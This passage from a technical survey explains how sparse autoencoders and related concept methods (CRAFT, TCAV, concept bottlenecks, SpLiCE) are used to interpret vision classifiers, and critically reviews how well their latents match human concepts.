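The columns of $W$ are the concepts, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so concepts can't cancel one another. This constraint tends to make the factors sparse without a separate penalty. It also requires nonnegative activations, so the method can't be applied directly to the tokens of most transformers.

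For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the coefficients again, as in the original sparse coding. To find out which concepts matter, it multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and runs the changed activations through the rest of the network. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all masks except } i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

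where $Y$ is the network's output. The index is the share of the output's variation that remains when every other concept's mask is held still. In a deletion test that removed concepts instead of pixels, this ranking found influential concepts sooner than a ranking by TCAV scores did.

CRAFT also draws a heat map for each concept. An optimisation produces the concept coefficients, so they have no explicit formula to differentiate, but the implicit function theorem gives their gradient at the solution. Grad-CAM or a similar method can then use this gradient to trace a concept back to the pixels. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map only marked a region of the image. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and something like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. Fel and colleagues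 named these concepts by looking at the crops, so the explanation is plausible but depends on their interpretation.

A concept that looks muddled may be several concepts that the network has merged by that layer. In that case, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which can separate the merged concepts.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

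Some of the first results with sparse autoencoders on an image classifier came from InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had found neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a particular angle, but some angles were missing from the set. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and found latents that matched the known neurons, along with others that responded to several of the missing angles.

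One neuron had puzzled the earlier researchers because it responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder. Consistent with this, a stronger L1 penalty weakened it and strengthened the other two. These were selected examples from a very early report, and Gorton did not try to show how typical they were.

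In the later paper *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues reinterpret the new detectors using a dictionary whose units are blocks of several directions, so that one unit can represent a property that varies continuously. One block covered curves at every angle. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop in activation space, and the neurons and Gorton's latents each covered part of this loop. An ordinary autoencoder has to split such a loop among several latents, because each latent has only one direction, so the number of curve latents depends partly on the size of the dictionary. On DINOv3, a large vision transformer, the blocks used about three dimensions each on average, even when they could use up to 16. Single directions may therefore represent many of that network's concepts poorly.

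### From a trained classifier to a named latent

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* goes through the whole procedure on a convolutional network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy:

1. Choose a layer. Here it is the last one before average pooling, which produces 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid.
2. Run the training images through the frozen classifier and treat each of the 49 locations as a separate activation.
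3. Train the autoencoder on these activations. This one has 8,192 latents and uses an L1 penalty.
4. For each latent, collect the 50 image patches from the test set where its value is highest.
5. Look at the patches and give the latent a name, if they have something in common.
6. Change the latent and measure what happens to the prediction.

Choices at every step can affect the result. On a transformer whose head uses only the class token, the autoencoder's input has to come from a layer before the last round of attention, as it does for Grad-CAM. Stevens and colleagues therefore use the second-to-last of twelve layers. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) use the same layer of CLIP. They train an autoencoder with 49,152 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of the class token and all 196 patch tokens.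 Every patch gets its own code, so a latent's heat map shows its value in each patch.

Such a heat map is accurate only if each patch's token describes that patch, which isn't always true. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, fed image tokens into a language model and checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's latent lay on the object. The token lay on the object 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, but only 20.1% of the time with CLIP. They used an autoencoder trained on text, so the figure for one trained on CLIP's patches may be higher. Lim and colleagues show some CLIP latents that do mark the right region, such as one for hens.

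Most locations in a photograph are background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled locations with large activations more often when collecting training data.

Naming the latents takes more judgment than the other steps. Lim and colleagues choose which latents to inspect using statistics such as how often a latent is active and how many classes activate it. They found no clear meaning in most latents that were rarely and weakly active across many classes, while one of the clearer latents responded to the printed word "MILK". Gorton warns that looking only at the images that activate a latent most strongly can make it seem more specific to one concept than it is, and therefore samples images from ten levels of activation.

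In the aircraft study, a latent named after rear landing gear also responded to engines, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. "Part of a 737" might be a better name. None of the eight latents chosen for closer study responded to just one clearly defined part.

### Changing a latent

The names are hypotheses, and changing a latent tests whether the classifier uses it. Stevens and colleagues encode the activation, change one or more latents, decode the result and run it through the rest of the network. They also compute the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and add it back afterwards. If only latent $k$ changes, from $z_k$ to $z_k'$, everything else cancels and the new activation is

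$$x' = x + (z_k' - z_k)\,d_k.$$

The intervention therefore moves the original activation along one atom. In the zebra network, with head weights of 2 for stripes and 0.5 for grass, the activation (1.2, 1.6) has a zebra logit of 3.2. Setting the reeds latent from 2 to 0 lowers the logit to 0, which would show that reeds wrongly raise the zebra logit. A dictionary with only stripes and grass would split the same logit into 2.4 for stripes and 0.8 for grass.

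Stevens and colleagues selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a latent that responded to blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another experiment, the network labelled each part of a beach scene. Suppressing a "sand" latent everywhere changed the label of the sand to "earth" and "water" but barely affected the rest of the picture. Both results match the latents' names, but they are individual demonstrations and do not show how often such an intervention works.

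The aircraft study measured averages and found much smaller effects. Setting one latent to zero at all 49 locations lowered the correct logit by only 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class, even though the researcher used the images where the latent was strongest. Blurring the 3 × 3 block of cells around the latent's strongest location lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random block changed 4.5% of them. The latents therefore located important regions, but blurring removes everything in a region, including evidence that other latents represent, so it provides little evidence about the named part. The paper suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many latents and locations.

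Removing many latents together has a clearer effect. Lim and colleagues sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy by switching off the latents most often active for each ImageNet class. Switching off the same number of random latents made little difference until the number became large.

They then used the autoencoder to study how CLIP changes when researchers adapt it to a new task by adding a few trained tokens. On most of 11 datasets, nearly all of the strongest latents for a class were the same before and after adaptation, even though accuracy rose. The adapted model seemed to connect existing concepts to the classes better. On a set of satellite images, however, about four new latents per class became prominent. Because the autoencoder was trained on the original CLIP, it may miss concepts that appear only after adaptation, so the overlap could look larger than it is.

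Changing a latent can change the prediction without showing which visual property the latent represents. To identify the property, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a latent only in the patches that account for most of its activation, then turn the edited activations back into pictures with a decoder trained to reconstruct images from patch tokens. The images that most strongly activated one latent all showed birds with pale tails, so it could have represented tail colour, tail position or flight. Increasing the latent made the tail whiter in the reconstructed picture, suggesting that it represents colour.

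These pictures were tested by asking a language model which of two new images would activate a latent more. On one set of bird images, adding the pictures to examples of high and low activation raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8%. Accuracy rose in seven of eight settings, usually by one or two percentage points.

Edits to patch latents moved them in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Class-token latents, which the researchers changed through combinations of patch latents, moved as intended 87.0% of the time. Both the autoencoder and the image decoder introduce errors, so a strange picture may come from those errors rather than from the latent.

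### What the dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation, and the classifier can use the part that is missing. If a linear head with weights $w_c$ follows directly, the logit divides into

$$w_c \cdot x = \sum_k z_k\,(w_c \cdot d_k) + w_c \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + w_c \cdot e,$$

apart from the head's own bias. The sum gives each latent's contribution. The last term is the part of the logit that no latent explains.

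Researchers usually measure how well the reconstruction works with $R^2$, the share of the activations' variance that it captures. For ordinary TopK autoencoders on three vision models and two datasets, Jacquier and colleagues obtained values between 0.66 and 0.87. Allowing more latents per image raises $R^2$ but gives people more latents to interpret. On CLIP with ImageNet, $R^2$ rose from 0.775 with 32 latents per image to 0.873 with 128.

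A reconstruction can have a high $R^2$ and still lose information that matters to the classifier. Suppose the zebra network has a third channel for manes, with small values but a head weight of 10. An activation of (1.2, 1.6, 0.1) then has a zebra logit of 2.4 + 0.8 + 1 = 4.2. A dictionary without an atom for manes can still reconstruct (1.2, 1.6, 0), which captures 99.75% of the activation's squared length but only 76% of the logit.

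Running the classifier on the reconstruction alone is a better test. When Lim and colleagues did this with every latent switched on, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. The dictionary therefore captured most of the information needed for classification, although overall accuracy could hide changes in individual predictions.

To gauge how much error is tolerable, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Classification hardly got worse until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. Ten of the 18 ordinary autoencoders that Jacquier and colleagues trained had an $R^2$ below 0.8. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because rounding adds a little error everywhere, whereas an autoencoder may omit a rare concept.

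The error also complicates interventions. Adding it back keeps the rest of the activation intact but also restores any part of the concept that the dictionary missed. In the shrinkage example, the latent for reeds had a value of 1.9 instead of 2, so setting it to zero leaves 0.1 of the reeds in the activation. If the dictionary had captured only half of the reeds, the other half would remain, and the classifier could still use it.

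## How well sparse autoencoder features match human concepts

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still have few latents that match concepts a person would name. Sometimes one concept is split across several latents. There may be one latent for striped animals and another for striped cloth, but none for stripes in general. In a related failure called absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some examples of its concept because more specialised latents cover them. A "striped" latent might respond to tigers and shirts but not to zebras, because a separate "zebra" latent already includes their stripes. Training for sparsity encourages this because it favours activating one latent over two. Absorption is hard to notice because every picture that activates the "striped" latent does show stripes.

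Concepts that usually occur together can also merge into one latent. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the latent that best matched the label "sports ball". The four pictures that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball.

Dead latents are easier to count and seem less serious. In the ordinary TopK autoencoders that Jacquier and colleagues trained, at most 200 of the 8,192 latents never activated on the test images.

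### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce two different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each of several autoencoder designs four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the atoms of two dictionaries so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. An average of 1 would mean that the two dictionaries contained the same atoms.

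For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs was only 0.54. The researchers read a value near 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are new. But the average would be the same if every atom had a moderately similar partner. Either way, the name a user gives to a latent may not apply to anything in the next run.

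Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, builds each atom from real activations. In the relaxed version, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $D$ is an atom, $C$ holds 32,000 cluster centres of the training activations, each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. Without the correction, every atom is a weighted average of the centres. In the zebra network, whose activations are never negative, this would rule out an atom such as (1, −1).

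The table gives the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms.

| Method | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The remedy reduces reconstruction accuracy by almost nothing. Some of the stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised, though. The published code starts every atom at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share their centres begin with the same dictionary.

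Two runs can also learn the same wrong atoms, so Fel and colleagues tested the dictionaries on collages of four different objects. They gave the autoencoder as many latents as there were kinds of object, between 9 and 20. On DINOv2, the best latent for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 94% in the relaxed archetypal design and 81% in TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80% if all kinds were equally common, so the TopK result is poor even with the right number of latents.

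Another test compared the atoms with the head's weights for each class. On a ResNet50 with 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest atom rose from 0.31 with TopK to 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal design, so the archetypal atoms lie closer to directions the head uses. But an atom that matched a class's weights perfectly would detect the class rather than a concept behind it. In the zebra network, such an atom would be proportional to (2, 0.5), which mixes stripes with grass.

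### Matching latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with existing human labels for images. They used the bird dataset, with all 312 of its attributes, and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) with 128 to 4,096 latents on whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

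Researchers treat each latent as on or off in each image and compare it with an attribute's labels. Precision is the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and a variant, F0.5, gives precision more weight.

Suppose a dictionary has three latents that might match "striped", and four pictures are available:

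| Latent responds to | Zebra on grass | Tiger on snow | Striped shirt | Horse on grass | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped animals | on | on | off | off | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| striped cloth | off | off | on | off | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| stripes or grass | on | on | on | on | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The merged latent has the highest F1 of any single latent, although it doesn't distinguish zebras from horses. To allow for a concept being split across latents, Klotz and colleagues build a group of latents and count the group as on if any member is on. They pick the best latent, set aside the labelled images it covers, pick the best latent for the rest, and stop when the group's F1 no longer improves. With F0.5 as the selection score, the procedure picks "striped animals" first and "striped cloth" second, and the pair matches the label perfectly. With F1, it picks the merged latent and stops at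 an F1 of 0.86.

Attributes were often split across several latents. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per attribute with one TopK autoencoder, about half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and a few used more than ten. For their main results, they allowed up to three. They also subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger dictionary is more likely to match an attribute by chance.

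### Editing one thing in the picture

A latent can match the label "striped breast" without representing stripes, for example by responding to a species that usually has them. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 bird pairs, it replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a striped one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object. The researchers checked many of the bird pairs and all the scene pairs by hand, and estimate that up to about 10% of the unchecked bird pairs are faulty.

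The group of latents matched to the new attribute should switch on, and the group matched to the old one should switch off. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in the two groups, each between −1 and 1, the score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

A perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds and 1 on the scenes, where nothing is added.

Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. With TopK on CLIP's bird activations, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, both scores rose until the dictionary had roughly 512 to 1,024 latents, after which the response to edits declined in three of the four designs but matching did not. A large dictionary may include latents for particular species or settings, which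 would predict the labels well but hardly react when only the labelled property changes.

The bird results may partly reflect a shortage of data, because two of the designs reconstructed new bird images less well as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the scene results, where reconstruction kept improving with dictionary size. The decline was also milder on DINOv2, where the Matryoshka design responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, which seems sensible for CLIP but not as a general rule.

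Every autoencoder matched the labels less well than a linear classifier trained on the same activations and the labels, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the autoencoders had not isolated in a few latents. Some attributes may have been too rare to isolate. None of the four pictures that most activated the latents that had been matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts.

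The edits also changed latents that should have stayed the same. Groups of latents matched to attributes the generator had not changed switched on or off in 21% of cases on the birds and 12% on the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but an error in about one case in five on the birds matters to someone who wants to read off a single attribute.

### When similar pictures count as a concept

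Few datasets have labels, so researchers often use a score that doesn't need them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measure whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between all pairs of images, as computed by a separate network, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly.

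In a test of the score, 71 participants answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of pictures seemed more focused on a single thing. Their majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, so the score is reliable only for large differences.

By this measure, autoencoders help a great deal. In each of the five CLIP layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best latent of a BatchTopK autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with a dictionary no larger than the layer, which suggests that sparsity alone helps. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00.

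These figures describe only the best unit in each layer, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of latents. A latent that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Averages over all latents are lower. For the TopK autoencoders that Jacquier and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the average with 32 active latents per image was 0.50 on CLIP and 0.35 on a vision transformer trained as a classifier. With 128 active latents, the averages fell to 0.42 and 0.16. The penalty on unselected latents raised the transformer's average from 0.35 to 0.47.

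A high score means that the images look alike, not necessarily that they share a concept. A latent for zebras will usually score higher than a latent for stripes, because striped things such as zebras, shirts and flags mostly look different otherwise. Jacquier and colleagues also report class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. This measure has the same bias, since a perfect "striped" latent would have low purity because many classes have stripes.

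The average monosemanticity score hardly changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. A second score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to labels, failed this check on birds but not on scenes. A third, which measures whether similar images remain neighbours in the latent code, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. By contrast, label matching dropped clearly, and the response to edits fell almost to zero. Monosemanticity was designed for scoring single latents, though, not for judging a whole dictionary by its average.

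### Asking a language model to predict the latent

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted another test from research on language models. If someone can describe what a latent responds to, the description should help predict when it will be active. Their automated explanation score works as follows:

1. Cut images into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate the latent, along with the latent's values, and ask what the latent responds to.
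3. Give a language model that explanation and the captions from ten other images, five that strongly activate the latent and five random ones, and ask it to predict the latent's value in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

For one autoencoder, the average score was 0.35 with the real captions and about zero with shuffled ones, so the predictions depended on what was in the squares. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the captions left out the property it responds to.

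The researchers also gave the task to people, who worked with the pictures themselves. For a latent named "branches", the language model scored 0.66 and the participants averaged 0.51. For one named "water", the scores were 0.88 and 0.63. The model's and the participants' scores for individual images correlated at 0.62. This is encouraging but very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87, because it comes from 16 usable participants, two latents and 14 images.

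They then compared the explanation score with the usual measures on 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three vision networks and three datasets. Their published results give these correlations:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity and explanation score | −0.33 |
| Reconstruction ($R^2$) and explanation score | 0.22 |
| Share of active latents and distance of atoms from real activations | 0.79 |
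| Share of active latents and largest overlap between atoms | −0.91 |
| Distance of atoms from real activations and largest overlap between atoms | −0.86 |

Neither monosemanticity nor reconstruction predicted well whether a language model could explain the latents. The −0.91 result also fits poorly with the theory behind sparse autoencoders, which predicts that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular atoms occur together. Here, the sparser autoencoders had atoms that overlapped more.

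The share of active latents is almost constant within each design, at about 50%, 20% or 0.8%, so correlations with it mostly reflect differences between the three designs. Two of the designs were barely sparse. TopK, at 20%, used about 2,460 of its 12,288 latents for a patch whose activation has at most 768 entries. It had the lowest explanation scores, between 0.02 and 0.16, but these may be weak evidence about the far sparser TopK autoencoders that most researchers use. The sparsest design, which picks 100 atoms one after another, scored between 0.28 and 0.43.

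The formula for monosemanticity is another likely source of disagreement. Pach and colleagues describe a weighted average, but their printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight, and Chiaburu and colleagues use it as printed. If a latent is fully active in 2 of 100 images and inactive in the rest, and those two images have a similarity of 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9, but the printed formula gives 0.9 × 2 / (100 × 99), or about 0.0002. The printed formula therefore gives rarely active latents tiny scores, however clear their meaning. This could explain why the sparsest autoencoders had the lowest monosemanticity. It could also explain why Chiaburu and colleagues found original neurons slightly more monosemantic than latents (0.060 against 0.050), when Pach and colleagues had found the opposite by a wide margin.

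### Dictionaries made of random directions

A trained dictionary should do better than a random one on any test of whether it has found real concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They held one part of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. The table gives the results for one layer of Gemma. Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a topic such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

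| BatchTopK autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents whose atoms stayed near random directions also scored 0.88 on an automated explanation test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They criticize the tests, not sparse autoencoders as such.

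The atoms in the second row are only partly random, despite the row's name. Each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Completely fixed atoms did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Their good probing result is more troubling, and is probably due to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its 73,728 latents will match almost any topic by luck.

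The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The experiment supports the suspicion that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing rare concepts, although these directions were independent of one another, unlike real concepts.

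For images, Korznikov and colleagues only looked at pictures that activated trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained latents were clearer than random ones, but many were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' test with edited pictures is better evidence that training matters, since untrained autoencoders scored almost zero. But a completely untrained autoencoder is a weaker baseline than one with only its atoms fixed.

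### Concepts that are not single directions

All these tests assume that a concept is one direction or a small group of directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, after training a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on DINOv2. For instance, information about a patch's position shrinks to about two dimensions in the later layers. An autoencoder has to cover that plane with several latents, as it does with the loop of curve angles in InceptionV1.

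One proposal is that a token is a sum of mixtures. One mixture might place it near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colours and a third near "fluffy" among the textures. On this view, a concept is a region around a landmark such as "rabbit". This fits self-attention, in which a layer adds up the weighted averages that its heads produce.

This matters for interventions because a region, unlike a direction, has an edge. If a token's colour is a mixture whose weights add up to 1, it can't be more than entirely brown. Doubling a "brown" latent from there would create an activation that no image produces, so the classifier's response would reveal little about how it treats brown animals. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and the same dictionary of single directions captured over 88% of the variance with only eight active latents per token.

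The dictionary also contained latents that were active everywhere except on a particular object, and the classification head relied on them. Their heat maps mark the background, so a user could easily name them after grass or sky and miss that they help identify the object.

### What would show that a classifier uses a concept

If a latent is named "striped", the name should be checked on images that weren't used to choose it, including new kinds of striped objects and grass without stripes. The latent should stop activating when only the stripes are edited out of an image, and a similar latent should appear when the autoencoder is retrained. Passing these tests would show that the latent represents stripes, but not that the classifier uses it.

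To test use, one can edit the picture and then hold the latent at its old value. Removing the stripes from the zebra photograph changes its activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and lowers the logit from 2.5 to 0.5. If the "striped" atom is (1, 0) and the latent fell from 1 to 0, restoring it returns the logit to 2.5, so the latent accounts for the whole effect. If the dictionary had captured only half of the stripes and the latent fell from 0.5 to 0, restoring it would raise the logit only to 1.5. In general, the share of the effect that the latent accounts for is

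$$\frac{S_{\text{held}} - S_{\text{edited}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{edited}}},$$

which is 0.5 in the second case. Restoring other latents by the same amount should have much less effect. If the concept has split, one has to hold the whole group.

Klotz and colleagues did the first half of this test, using edited pictures but no classifier, and propose steering a classifier through the matched latents as a next step. The aircraft study came closer to the second half. Setting latents to zero barely changed the logits, but the study had no pictures in which only the named part had changed. A positive result would hold only for the classifier tested, since another head on the same activations could give stripes a weight of zero.

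## What sparse autoencoders share with concept vectors and bottlenecks

TCAV's concept vectors, the rows of a linear concept layer, and the atoms of a sparse autoencoder are all directions in activation space. The methods differ in what they multiply a direction by.

### The same product in each method

The picture of reeds has the activation (1.2, 1.6) and a zebra logit of 3.2. A sparse autoencoder with the atom (0.6, 0.8) gives it a latent value of 2. With head weights of 2 for stripes and 0.5 for grass, the atom contributes

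$$2 \times (2 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 2 \times 1.6 = 3.2,$$

which is the whole logit. The factor in brackets, 1.6, is the rate at which the zebra logit rises along the atom. This is the directional derivative that TCAV computes for a concept vector before keeping only its sign. A user who tested "reeds" with the vector (0.6, 0.8) would get a TCAV score of 1 for "zebra", even if no zebra photograph contained reeds. The autoencoder also multiplies by the latent, so reeds contribute nothing to a photograph where that latent is off.

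A class activation map adds up the same kind of product, with the channels as its atoms. If (1.2, 1.6) were the activation of one cell, the map would give that cell 1.2 × 2 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 3.2. An autoencoder applied to every cell divides the same value among its own atoms:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_m z_m(i,j)\,(w_c \cdot d_m) + w_c \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + w_c \cdot e(i,j),$$

where $z_m(i,j)$ is the value of latent $m$ in the cell and $e(i,j)$ is the reconstruction error there. Apart from the constant and the error, the class activation map is a weighted sum of the latents' heat maps. The autoencoder can therefore suggest which property of a bright region mattered, provided that the latents have the right names.

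A linear bottleneck also multiplies directions by activations and weights, but it can divide the same logit differently. Suppose its two concepts are "striped", with the direction (1, 0), and "reeds", with (0.6, 0.8). Head weights of 1.625 and 0.625 reproduce the zebra logit for every image, because

$$1.625\,(1, 0) + 0.625\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.5).$$

The picture of reeds scores 1.2 for "striped" and 2 for "reeds", and the bottleneck attributes 1.95 of the logit to stripes and 1.25 to reeds. An autoencoder with the same two atoms attributes all 3.2 to reeds. Both sets of attributions add up to the logit, but they differ because the bottleneck decomposes the class's weights into concept directions, while the autoencoder decomposes the activation. The two methods give the same attributions only if the directions are perpendicular.

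### Where the methods part

| Method | Who chooses the concepts | How the directions are fitted | Must they rebuild the activation? | Does the decision depend only on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | the user | one at a time | no | no |
| Original bottleneck | the people who label the data | together, through a shared encoder | no | yes |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | the user | one at a time | no | yes, without a side channel |
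| Sparse autoencoder | nobody in advance | together | approximately | no |

Fitting the directions jointly can prevent some entanglement. If a TCAV user makes a "striped" vector from the safari album, adding a separate "grass" vector does not remove the grass from it. In an autoencoder, a stripe atom that contained grass would add grass to the reconstruction of every zebra on sand, increasing the error. Training penalizes this mixing only if stripes sometimes occur without grass.

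The need to rebuild the activation favours whatever is large in it over what the class depends on, as in the example with the manes.

### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* argues that bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders learn the same geometric structure, a cone. A dictionary's cone contains every direction you can get by adding its atoms with nonnegative weights. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quadrant between the stripe and grass axes. It contains the reeds direction, (0.6, 0.8), but not (0.71, −0.71), the vector a linear classifier found for stripes when brightness varied.

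The paper hypothesizes that a good autoencoder's cone should contain a bottleneck's concept directions, each built from only a few atoms. It treats the bottleneck as a partial reference, since the autoencoder may also find concepts nobody labelled.

Coverage, the most direct test, measures how much of the bottleneck directions' squared length sparse, nonnegative sums of atoms can rebuild. Predictability is the $R^2$ of a linear model that predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from the latents. Agreement compares an image's 20 strongest latents, each matched to a concept, with its 20 strongest bottleneck concepts. Alignment measures how closely latents and concepts correlate in direction and in when they are active. The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones.

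| Network and images | Autoencoder | Coverage | Predictability | Agreement | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, birds | untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | untrained | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
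| DINOv2, ImageNet | untrained | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Training improves every measure except coverage, which gets much worse. The paper explains that random atoms inflate coverage. In a plane, three atoms at equal angles can combine to form any direction, and many random atoms in a larger space come close to doing the same.

That doesn't explain why the trained dictionary for DINOv2 recovers only about 1% of the prescribed directions, which is hard to reconcile with the containment hypothesis. One possible reason is that a bottleneck's direction is used to detect a concept, and may subtract other channels to cancel noise, while an atom is used to rebuild the activation. The closest point in the quadrant to (0.71, −0.71) is (0.71, 0), so the coverage is only 0.5, even though the dictionary has exactly the right atom for stripes.

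The high predictability is also limited evidence, because an untrained autoencoder already reaches 0.85 on birds. The concept scores being predicted come from a jointly trained bottleneck, the type most prone to leakage, so latents that predict the species could partly predict those scores too. The shared algebra makes the methods comparable, but these measurements don't show that they find the same concepts.

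### A dictionary made of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, keep sparse coding but choose the dictionary in advance. Their method works in CLIP's shared space for images and text:

1. Take the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, leaving out near-duplicates.
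2. Encode each one with CLIP's text encoder, subtract the average and rescale the result to length 1. These vectors are the atoms, the columns of $C$.
3. Centre and rescale the image's encoding $z$ in the same way, using the average for images. This step is needed because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the space.
4. Find the nonnegative weights $w$ that minimise $\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$.

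An image usually gets 5 to 20 words, and no one has to train a dictionary or name its atoms. Averaging the words over a class can reveal a bias in the data. For example, "lilac flowers" was prominent for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images showed purple flowers.

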